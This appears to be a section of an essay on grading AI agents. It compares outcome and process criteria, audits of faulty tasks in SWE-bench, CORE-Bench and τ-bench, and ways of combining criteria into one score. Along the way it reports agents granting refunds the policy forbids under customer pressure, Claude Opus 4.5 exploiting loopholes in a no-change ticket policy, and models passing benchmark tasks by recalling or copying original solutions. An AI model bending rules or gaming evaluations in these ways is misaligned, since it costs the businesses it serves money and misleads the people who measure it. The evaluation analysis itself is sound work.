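### Giving in to a persistent customer

A pass rate can also hide what kind of failure an agent is prone to. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, picked 13 τ-bench airline tasks in which the simulated customer keeps pushing for something the policy forbids. A model judge then looked for runs in which the agent gave in to this pressure and granted, or committed to granting, a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy clearly ruled out. Mistakes made without pressure did not count.

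Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores on the airline tasks, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often. Most of these runs are not corrupt successes, because an improper refund changes the database and τ-bench marks the run as failed. But the score counts that failure the same as a mistake on a legitimate rebooking, so it doesn't show which agents give refunds to anyone who insists.

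An airline would care about the difference because customers who learn that insisting works will insist more often, and the second agent's results will then get worse. Both models are old, and the factor of four is a rough estimate from only 13 tasks. Still, a pass^5 score could not have shown the airline this risk.

### The argument for judging only results

The argument for outcome criteria is that results are what matter. Someone who uses an agent wants the ticket changed or the bug fixed, and finding an unexpected shortcut to that result is also a sign of ability. Kirgis and colleagues summarise this view as "a win is a win", but they reject it.

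The claim is sound, but it justifies more checking than τ-bench performs. The customer who expects a 5 p.m. departure will wait six hours at the airport, and the customer who agreed to $69 has paid $209, and both of these are results for the customer. If evaluators count what the customer paid, agreed to and was told as part of the outcome, they can reject most of the runs in Cao and colleagues' examples without prescribing how an agent should work.

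Anthropic's engineering guide reports that agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody foresaw. It therefore advises against requiring particular tool calls in a particular order, and recommends grading what the agent produced instead of the path it took.

Grading agents on prescribed steps can penalize good work. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, a customer asked an agent to cancel duplicate flight bookings, and it cancelled the right ones. It lost points partly because it didn't retrieve the bookings again afterwards, a step in the plan the grading model had predicted for the task.

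*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) defends checklists of steps, but one of its cases shows the difficulty with them. The researchers asked agents how many points the drivers older than 28 had scored in a Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer, 46, but scored 84 out of 100 for compliance because it added the points itself instead of using the code tool. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 and got the answer wrong. Gritta and colleagues reply that the two scores measure different qualities and that evaluators should report both. They concede that leaving room for flexible paths is a tricky balance.

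The best-known unforeseen route is the loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench, though it supports the argument less well than it seems to. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, a report published with its release, the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets. The model got around this either by cancelling the ticket and booking a new one, or by upgrading the customer to a higher cabin class, where changes are allowed, and then changing the flight. It often did so for customers in distress, such as one who had to travel at a different time after a death in the family.

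The benchmark's expected outcome was a refusal, so these runs failed because of their results. An outcome criterion, too, can therefore penalize an unforeseen route if it leads to a state the task's author did not expect.

It is also unclear whether the route was valid. The policy's wording allowed it, but its apparent purpose was to prevent such changes. Yao and colleagues had used cancelling and rebooking as an example of a good response to a customer who wants to change a basic economy flight. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every way to make a change, the model stopped using the loopholes. The evaluator could not have settled this by choosing between outcome and process, because the airline first had to specify whether it wanted to allow such changes.

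### The argument for reading the log

The opposing argument starts from the purpose of an evaluation. An airline tests an agent on simulated customers only to learn how it will treat real ones. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark should predict behaviour in use, so an evaluator should ask whether the agent would still succeed if the circumstances changed slightly.

Suppose an airline's AI agent never verifies customers' identities. If every simulated customer is who they claim to be, this does no harm in the test, and a criterion that checks only the outcome passes every run. But an impostor could later cancel someone else's flight. Reading the log of any test run would reveal the missing check before anyone exploits it.

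Outcome criteria could catch this problem if the evaluator added a task with an impostor. The agent would then change the wrong person's booking and fail on the result. Such a task gives more direct evidence than the log does, because it shows what the agent does when the check matters. But evaluators can only write such tasks for dangers they anticipate. Kirgis and colleagues add that reading existing logs costs less than running more tests.

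The other main premise is that some harms leave no trace in the final state. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this premise with NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership on a shared public ledger called a blockchain. An owner can give another account permission to transfer a token. If an agent grants this permission and later withdraws it, the final state looks unchanged, but the other account could have taken the token in the meantime.

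Wang and colleagues collected 3,195 runs by 15 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and graded them in several ways. A grader that checked the final state accepted 63 runs that a grader that read the full log rejected, and 43 of these involved forbidden permissions. A stronger outcome grader, which also compared the final state with the starting state, still accepted 23. In most of those, the agent carried out only part of a request that the customer wanted done completely or not at all.

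These harms are real but were rare in this setting. The 63 runs are 2% of the total, and ignoring them raised no model's score by more than about three percentage points. But the graders' blind spot is much larger than this. The researchers also inserted violations into correct solutions, including 254 cases in which the agent grants a permission and then withdraws it. Comparing the start with the end missed 239 of them, so an agent that often behaved this way would nearly always pass. The full-log grader caught all 254.

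### Required steps and forbidden acts

Some process criteria require the agent to take certain steps and others forbid certain acts, and the two sides often talk about different kinds. The objection about unforeseen routes applies mainly to required steps. Wang and colleagues' grader uses a list of things that must not happen, such as moving an unrelated asset or signing with an account that the agent may not use. They wrote 366 legitimate alternative solutions to their tasks, and the full-log grader accepted every one. The researchers thought of these alternatives themselves, so the result can't show that an unforeseen route would pass. But a route that reaches the goal and avoids everything on the list should pass.

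Suppose one grader for the refund task compares the booking before and after the agent acts. Another requires the agent to look up the booking and then the fare rule. A third forbids the agent from issuing a refund or saying anything false about one.

| What the agent does | Booking unchanged | Required lookups | Forbidden acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up both, declines and explains | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
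| Looks up the booking, then declines correctly from the policy in its instructions | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Looks up both, then promises a refund | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Looks up both, pays the refund, then reverses it | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Does nothing | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

Only the first two runs are acceptable, and none of the graders judges all five correctly. The grader that checks for required lookups does worst, because it rejects a good refusal and accepts a false promise. The grader that checks for forbidden acts fails only on the idle agent, which breaks no rules because it does nothing. An evaluator can fix this by also requiring that the customer received a correct answer. A grader that requires an unchanged booking, a correct answer and no forbidden acts accepts the first two runs and rejects the rest, while leaving the agent free to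 choose its own steps.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, confirms that an agent can follow the rules without doing the work well. In 165 of its tasks, the grader checks for forbidden actions or changes to protected records. Nemotron Super 3 120B passed all of these checks on 95.2% of those tasks, the highest share of any model, but ranked 14th overall.

Some steps are still mandatory. Even Anthropic's guide, which warns against prescribing a path, includes a sample grader for a refund task that requires the agent to verify the customer's identity. The evaluator can usually rewrite such a requirement as a prohibition. For example, the agent must not change a booking before verifying the customer's identity. This protects the customer just as well, and it doesn't fail an agent that answers a general question about fares without asking for identification. Similarly,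 a rule requiring the customer's consent becomes a ban on charging more than the customer agreed to.

A rule that the agent must use a calculator is harder to defend, because its purpose is a correct total, which the evaluator can check directly. In one run that Sharma and colleagues describe, the agent added $248 and $259 without the tool and correctly got $507. An airline might still insist on the tool because the agent could get the next sum wrong, which is legitimate if its instructions say the tool is compulsory. Sharma and colleagues recommend that developers mark which instructions are binding and which are only advice. Otherwise, the evaluator has to guess which departures should fail a run.

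What a prohibition covers also determines whether code can detect violations. A refund payment appears in the log as a tool call with an amount, so code can find it reliably. A false promise can take any wording, so a model or a person has to recognise it. In the *Claw-Eval* test, a model judge missed 12 violations of the kind code can find. When it was also given the server's own records, it missed the same 12 and added two false alarms.

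## Criteria that reject correct work

The grader that required two lookups rejected an agent that had correctly declined the refund, because the agent took the fare rule from its instructions instead of looking it up. Neither the customer nor the airline had asked for the second lookup. Most false failures occur because a criterion requires something the task doesn't, and a good run happens not to do it. Evaluators can overlook such faults for a long time, since a wrongly rejected run looks just like a weak agent's failure.

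The extra demand can enter the criterion in several ways.

| Fault | What goes wrong | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict test | The task leaves a detail open, but the grader accepts only one version of it | The grader looks for the exact sentence "Your fare is non-refundable" |
| Unstated requirement | The grader checks for extra work that nobody requested | The agent must also record the complaint in the customer's file |
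| Misleading instruction | The agent fails if it does what the task says | The policy forbids the refund, but the answer key contains one |
| Wrong tolerance | The grader accepts too small a range of values | The customer asks roughly what the ticket cost in euros, the agent says 196, and the grader accepts only 195.87 |

OpenAI first called the top two faults "narrow tests" and "wide tests". It later renamed the second "underspecified prompts", which places the problem in the instructions instead of the grader. Both names for the second fault fit, because the evaluator could fix the mismatch by dropping the check or by telling the agent about it.

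A small omission or error in a task's instructions can cause a grader to reject correct work. Anthropic says that a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check one particular location. Anthropic also reports that METR found a misleading instruction in its own benchmark. Several tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only scores above it. Claude models lost marks for following the instruction, while models that ignored it did better.

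### Hidden demands in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having engineers screen out tasks with unfair tests. In February 2026, it reported an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) still had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. About 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests, and 7 had other problems.

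The pylint task described earlier has a narrow test, because its test file imports a function whose name, `get_annotation`, does not appear in the request. A task from sympy, a Python library for algebra, has a wide test. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. For example, when a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, 0 is a solution because both 0⁵ and 289 (17 × 17) leave no remainder when divided by 17. An agent can fix this by adding a check for that case.

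The sympy developers, however, had resolved three reports about the function in one change, which also made it work when p is not prime. The benchmark's builders included the tests for the whole change but the description from only one report. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set of 500. If the reviewers judged correctly, the true share is at least that high, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Those probably have fairer tests, since o3 solved them consistently, but some may also have unstated requirements that o3 happened to meet. If no agent could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

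### Passing from memory

Models still pass some of these tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests for a change to Django use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions the parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it. Django's public release notes list such changes, and this information was evidently in the model's training data.

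OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the fix and the description when given only a task's identifier.

The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points out of 100, slightly more than the 6.0 points the best score had gained in the previous six months. Hidden demands can therefore affect comparisons between models. If two agents are equally good at repairing code but only one remembers the original solution, that one will pass and the other will fail. This doesn't prove that memory caused the rise in the best score.

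### Five per cent or sixteen

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier put the share of faulty tasks much lower, between 5% and 10%. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best leaderboard entries had solved, read 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the entries had solved gives 10%.

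They meant the 10% as an upper limit and judged strictly. For example, they counted a task as faulty because its description mentions only negative hours, while its tests also cover negative minutes. Even so, their upper limit is below OpenAI's lower limit.

The estimates differ partly because the two groups read different tasks and partly because different numbers of people read them. OpenAI used at least six reviewers per task and investigated a fault if any one of them raised it, which is bound to turn up more faults. Brand and Denain also assumed that tasks solved by most of the leading entries were sound, although a model that has memorised the original repair can solve an unsound one. OpenAI's 16% is the better estimate because its audit covered more than three times as many tasks and its published examples are easy to check, although it has an interest in the answer because it sells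 models that are scored on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it reports its own results, still cites the 5% to 10% estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its builders had tried to prevent hidden demands by adding a list of requirements to each task, with details of how the original solution worked.

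*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post published the day after the recommendation, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. It found that the lists often specify details that the tests never check, and that some tests are wrong. In flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, one operator should return "true" when a value is not on a list. The developers had implemented it backwards, and their tests at the time contained the same mistake. One test checks whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and requires the answer "false", so an agent that correctly follows the description fails.

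The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The article also covers the audit that OpenAI published afterwards, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, and this time it named no replacement.

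These totals include tasks with the opposite fault, where weak tests pass incomplete work. The agents gave that label to 4.1% of the benchmark, and for 9.4% it was the label the engineers chose most often. Without these tasks, about 23% of the benchmark is broken according to the agents and 25% according to the engineers. The two reviews differ mainly over weak tests and nearly agree on how many tasks are unfair to agents. The split is approximate because a task can have several faults. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had audited the whole set, independently reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

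Some of the unfair tasks contain contradictions. The Decoder reports that in one task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, the description called for one space but the hidden test required two. An agent would have to disobey its instructions to pass.

### Why METR found only one false failure

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) seems to contradict these audits. The maintainers in that study reviewed AI-written patches, including 31 that had failed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Those 31 patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%).

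A result of one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. METR also took the 31 patches from a pilot and a later check rather than choosing them at random. All 31 come from three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, while the faulty tasks that OpenAI describes come from pylint, sympy and Django. Django alone supplies nearly half of the benchmark.

METR's maintainers also applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's engineers, who asked whether the tests would reject code that works. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the patches that human developers had written, so they would probably have rejected some AI patches that worked but were badly written. If the tests fail such a patch, the result is wrong by OpenAI's standard but right by METR's.

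More importantly, the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted tasks with unfair tests, while METR counted issues for which the tests had rejected a good patch. An unfair test causes a false failure only if the agent's work lacks the hidden detail but is otherwise correct. An agent that misunderstands the pylint request should fail regardless of what the test file imports. Another agent may pass the unfair test by guessing the detail, inferring it from nearby code or remembering it.

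SWE-bench Pro's scores indicate that agents can pass some unfair tests. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If about 170 tasks are unfair, as the agents' review suggests, about 561 are fair, so the model must have passed at least 26 unfair ones even if it passed every fair one.

The share of faulty tasks therefore isn't enough to work out how many points an agent has lost. If an agent would solve half of the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the tests reject all of that work, its score is 8.2 points too low. A weaker agent that would solve only a tenth of them loses 1.6 points. Such rejections also affect METR's main result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted some, the gap between test scores and their verdicts is somewhat smaller than METR reported, though correcting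 for the one case in 27 barely changed it.

### A tolerance that shrank to nothing

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The agent receives a paper's code and data, runs the code, and answers questions about the output. Many answers are numbers, and some experiments give slightly different numbers each time. CORE-Bench therefore uses three manual runs of each task to calculate a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a new run 95% of the time, and accepts any answer within it.

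For three results with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula for this interval is:

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or about m ± 5s

If the three runs gave 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2, the standard deviation s was 0.1 and the grader accepted anything from about 95.6 to 96.6. If all three gave 96.124991, s was zero and the grader accepted only that exact number. The grader was therefore strictest with experiments that always give the same result, where rounding is the most likely reason for a different answer. Anthropic reports that the grader penalised the answer "96.12" when the expected value began 96.124991.

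Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, noticed such errors when he ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark. The team that runs the leaderboard checked his findings and published them in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Some tasks had the tolerance problem, and others could validly be read in more than one way. The team regraded the agent's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task, which had become impossible because the link to its dataset no longer worked. The score rose from 78% to 95%.

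The post doesn't mention checking for wrong answers that the grader accepted, so 95% could be slightly too high. Opus 4.5 is also the only model on the public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard with a manually validated score. Sonnet 4.5, in second place, was scored only by the automatic grader and may have lost points to the same errors, so a fair comparison uses the automatic scores for both, 78% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5.

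Anthropic's guide describes a larger jump, from 42% to 95%, but most of that came from a change of scaffold. Under the same automatic grader, Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's standard scaffold, and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming. The change of scaffold added 36 points, and regrading added the other 17. The effect of the scaffold also varied greatly between models.

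| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The team doesn't know why Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code when the others did better. An agent that fails a task because of an unsuitable scaffold has still failed it, so the low score is not a false failure. But someone who saw only the 42% could mistake the scaffold's limits for the model's.

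The grading errors had been in the benchmark from the beginning, but the best agents scored only about 20% at its release, so there were few correct answers for the grader to reject. Opus 4.5 also often solved tasks by a valid method that the benchmark's builders had not expected. A criterion that seemed adequate for weak agents can therefore become misleading as agents improve.

### Half of τ-bench's airline tasks

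Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. Two models then used the logs and expected answers to judge whether each run should have passed, without seeing how the benchmark had graded it. Finally, the researchers checked every task themselves.

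| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected solution breaks the airline's policy | 9 | The answer key cancels a basic economy ticket that meets none of the conditions for cancelling |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The instructions refer to a "wasted" certificate without defining it |
| The database, a tool or the grading code contains an error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

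The first kind of criterion is the reverse of the one in the refund task. It fails an agent that correctly refuses to cancel the ticket and passes one that breaks the policy by canceling it.

Across 13 models, the average pass^5 (the rate at which an agent passes a task five times out of five) was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The average on the 25 faulty tasks was therefore 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0).

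Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' ability by about half. The doubled score is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they began their search for faulty tasks with the ones that agents nearly always failed. Removing the 25 hardest tasks from a sound benchmark would also raise the average. The 40.0% score is a fair measure of the agents only if the excluded tasks are faulty, and it doesn't show that the agents would have passed those tasks once repaired.

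Whether a task is faulty is partly a matter of judgement. Researchers at Amazon had already audited the same tasks and flagged 24. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 20 of these too, and in total 29 tasks were flagged by at least one of the two groups. Of the model judges, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, 12 of which Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, 9 of which they considered sound. An evaluator who let either model delete tasks without a human check would have discarded many sound ones.

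### Two checks that contradict each other

A task can also contain one check that passes a piece of work and another that fails it. Cao and colleagues found an example while reading GPT-5's airline runs. A customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a basic economy ticket, then to change its date, then to add insurance. GPT-5 correctly refused all three requests. It then found her a new flight on the date she wanted for $186, which she could partly pay for with a $100 certificate, and she accepted.

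The policy allows agents to make new bookings, and the task's written requirements forbid only cancelling the old reservation or changing its flight. But the grader also compares the whole database with the expected final state, which has no new booking. If GPT-5 had completed the booking, this comparison would have failed the run.

In fact the run passed, because the simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book anything. Cao and colleagues describe a similar run in which a widower agreed to a $771 booking, but the conversation ended before the agent could make it. No good run failed in either case, so the two cases show a fault in the criterion but not how many points agents lose because of it. GPT-5 also made a mistake in the first run, when it tried to transfer the customer to a human after she had refused.

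The same fault could easily affect the refund task. If the criterion required the whole database to be unchanged, rather than just the booking, it would reject an agent that declined the refund and then sold the customer another ticket.

### Whether an unforeseen solution should pass

Careful reviewers could determine the right verdict in all these cases. The τ²-bench run described earlier is harder to judge. It failed because Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a basic economy ticket and then changed the flight instead of refusing.

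Upgrading a basic economy ticket to economy is clearly legitimate, since the expected solution to one of the τ-bench tasks that Cao and colleagues describe includes that upgrade. They also fault Kimi for telling a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified and not mentioning that the cabin can be upgraded. One evaluation therefore marks an agent down for leaving out the upgrade, which is the first step toward modifying the ticket, and another fails an agent for upgrading the ticket and then modifying it.

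The best reason to pass the run is that the written policy was the agent's only source for what the airline wanted. Every step complied with it, and the customer got the flight they needed. Failing the agent for violating an unwritten intention is like failing a programmer for not guessing the name `get_annotation`. Anthropic takes roughly this view when it says that the model found a better solution for the user.

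The comparison with `get_annotation` is imperfect, though, because an agent can't infer the function's name from the pylint request, while a competent employee might realise that the airline sells basic economy cheaply because customers can't change it. An agent that looks for gaps in the rules whenever a customer is upset could cost the airline a lot of money. If the agent in the refund task upgrades the ticket to a refundable fare and immediately refunds it, each step may comply with the written policy, but few airlines would think the agent had handled the request well.

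The right verdict therefore depends on what the task is meant to test. If it tests whether the agent follows the written policy, the run should pass. If it tests whether the agent protects the airline's interests in cases the policy doesn't cover, failing the run is defensible, but the agent then needs to be told that this is part of its job. τ²-bench gave the agent a policy to follow, which favours a pass.

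Still, changing the verdict to a pass would commit the airline to a practice it may not want. Anthropic's guide describes a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and this task doesn't meet that standard. The evaluator should leave it out of the score until the airline decides whether an upgraded ticket keeps its old restrictions. Otherwise, an agent that never notices the route will score higher than one that does.

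## Combining several criteria into one score

An airline that knows exactly how it wants a refund request handled still has several criteria to check. The agent should decline the refund, verify the customer's identity, explain the fare rule and be polite. Some runs will meet three of these criteria and miss the fourth. The evaluator needs a rule that combines the four results into a verdict or a number, and the same run can score anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the rule.

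### Averages, gates, checkpoints and profiles

A weighted average gives each requirement a weight that reflects its importance. If requirement i has weight wᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 when the run meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then:

score = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to grade research reports on questions from everyday life and work. Its 203 tasks have 4,014 requirements, about 20 per task, and expert annotators gave each requirement a weight between 0 and 1. A model judge decides which requirements a report meets, and every task counts equally in the final score. The annotators also labelled each requirement "must have" or "nice to have", but the formula doesn't use this label. If a task has 20 equally weighted requirements, a report that misses one must-have loses only 5 points out of 100.

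The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%. The benchmark's ranking of agents agreed closely with a human ranking (correlation 0.89), so the average seems to work for comparing agents. But a reader can't tell from that score how many reports lacked something essential.

A gate multiplies the score by 1 if the run meets a condition and by 0 if it doesn't. With gates g₁ to gₘ:

score = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₘ × (weighted average)

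If every criterion is a gate, the result is pass or fail. SWE-bench requires every test to pass, and the six conditions that Cao and colleagues added to τ-bench work the same way.

Partial credit by checkpoints divides a long task into milestones. An early example comes from Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated software company. In one task, the agent earns points for downloading a project's code, building the program and launching it as a server. Let C be 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Then:

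score = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × C

Xu and colleagues wanted to reward progress while still giving agents a strong incentive to finish, so an agent that earns nine points out of ten scores 0.45, and one that earns all ten points scores 1.

The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% on this formula. Its average share of the points was therefore 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3%. Finished tasks account for 30.3 of those percentage points, which leaves 18 spread over the 69.7% of tasks it didn't finish. It earned about 26% of the available points on those tasks on average, so it wasn't close to finishing most of them.

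A profile reports each result separately, as a list (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). This discards nothing, but it often doesn't show which agent is better. One agent clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every entry and better on at least one. If the entries were independent and the two agents evenly matched, one would clearly beat the other one time in 8 with four entries and one time in 2,048 with twelve. Real measures tend to rise and fall together, which makes a clear winner more likely, but someone choosing between two agents will usually have to decide which entries matter more.

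### The refund task under eight rules

Suppose the airline gives a weight of 5 to the correct decision, 2 to checking the customer's identity, 2 to explaining the policy and 1 to tone. An agent that fails only to explain the policy and an agent that fails only to check identity both score 8 out of 10. The first agent's mistake may lead a customer to call again, but the second agent may eventually let a caller cancel someone else's flight.

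Benchmark designers have invented several variants of partial credit that treat these two agents differently. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a requirement can have prerequisites, and it counts as failed if any of them failed. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) does nearly the reverse for some tasks, giving credit for earlier steps if the final product is correct. *AgencyBench* (2026) gives each run a graded score and passes any run that reaches 60%.

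The table shows the two agents' scores under each of these methods, using the airline's weights. For the prerequisite rule, we assume the identity check is a prerequisite for the decision.

| Rule | Skips the identity check | Skips the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, identity weight 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weighted average, identity weight 5 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Identity check as a gate | 0 | 0.80 |
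| Half the credit reserved for finishing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A failed prerequisite fails what depends on it | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| A correct final decision earns credit for earlier steps | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pass at 60% | Pass | Pass |
| Every requirement must hold | Fail | Fail |

It makes sense to credit an agent for earlier steps when its result is correct, if those steps matter only as a means to that result. In the wealth-management tasks, an agent that produced a correct spreadsheet must have read the input files, even if the grader found no record of this in the log. An identity check, however, matters in itself, and an agent can correctly refuse a request without making one.

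Raising the identity weight from 2 to 5 separates the two agents, but it also raises the score of the agent that skips the explanation from 0.80 to 0.85. Its work hasn't changed, but each of the other requirements is now a smaller part of the total. As the identity weight grows further, the score of the agent that skips the identity check approaches 0 and the other agent's score approaches 1, so the deduction for the missing explanation shrinks toward zero. A gate on the identity check gives scores of 0 and 0.80. Unlike any identity weight, it applies the full penalty for the missing check and keeps the deduction for the missing explanation.

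Weights also determine how failures on different criteria trade off against each other. Because the airline gave both requirements a weight of 2, failing to verify a customer counts exactly as much as failing to explain a refusal. Few people who assign weights think about them this way, and if someone asked the airline whether the two failures are equally bad, it would probably say no.

An agent could also explain the fare rule correctly and then pay the refund anyway "as an exception". If it checked the customer's identity and was polite, it scores 0.50. The idle agent also scores 0.50 if the script treats an unchanged booking as the correct decision. An identity gate reduces the idle agent's score to 0 but leaves the refunding agent at 0.50, so the airline would need to make the correct decision a gate as well.

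Averaging over runs can hide gate failures. An agent that skips the identity check in one run out of five, and is otherwise perfect, averages 0.80 under the identity gate. An agent that always checks identity but never explains also averages 0.80. To distinguish the two agents, the evaluator has to report both the average and how often runs failed the gate.

### How gates multiply a judge's mistakes

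Each added gate makes it more likely that good work is rejected. Suppose a criterion has six gates, and a model judge wrongly flags each of them in 3% of clean runs, independently. A clean run then passes all six with probability 0.97⁶, or about 83%, so the judge rejects about 17% of clean runs. To keep wrong rejections below 5%, the evaluator needs a judge that errs on each gate in fewer than 0.9% of clean runs.

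If the errors aren't independent, this estimate could be far too high but only slightly too low. The judge would reject only 3% of clean runs if its errors all fell on the same runs, and 18% if they never overlapped. Judges' errors probably overlap somewhat, because one oddly worded message can trigger several flags.

A flawless agent would lose only 3 points under an equally weighted average of the same six verdicts, but it loses 17 under gates. If the errors are also independent between runs, its pass^4 under gates is only 48%.

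An evaluator can limit the damage by using few gates and choosing ones that code can verify, such as the identity check. The clarity of an explanation is a poor gate because it needs a model judge. The judge that Wang, Jin and colleagues chose for LifeSearch agreed with human labels on 84% of requirements, so turning every must-have into a gate would probably reject many good reports. If a gate needs a model judge, people can reread only the runs it flagged, which takes far less time than rereading all of them.

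### Blockers in FrontierCode

FrontierCode, Cognition's set of programming tasks, combines gates with a weighted average. Lu and colleagues explain that the maintainer who writes a task divides its requirements into blockers and non-blockers. Blockers are requirements the code must meet before the maintainer would merge it, such as behaving correctly, running fast enough and not changing files that the agent should have left alone. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability and style. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other patch receives the weighted share of the requirements it meets.

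Each author had to write four solutions aimed at different scores between 0 and 100%, to check that the weights gave a sensible spread of scores. Authors also tried to pass with bad work, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and then with a valid but unusual solution.

What counts as a blocker is still a matter of judgement. Claude Opus 4.8's patch for the warnings task, described earlier, printed the right text but failed a blocker on how to use the new function, so it scored 0, the same as an empty patch. METR's study suggested that maintainers' standards vary, so another maintainer might have treated the same fault as a minor comment.

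Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has 43% more blockers than the previous version and draws its tasks from 55% more projects. The tasks also require larger changes.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
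| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from about 11 points to 28. The tasks also became larger, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the extra blockers.

Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% is the share of its runs that cleared every blocker, multiplied by the average score of those runs. It could have cleared the blockers in half of its runs and averaged 0.91 on them, or cleared them in 65% and averaged 0.70. The combined score shows only that the pass rate was at least 45.5%. The difference would matter to a maintainer, who would get more mergeable patches in the second case but tidier ones in the first. Cognition has published a separate pass rate, but Epoch AI's chart of the version 1.1 results shows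 only the combined score.

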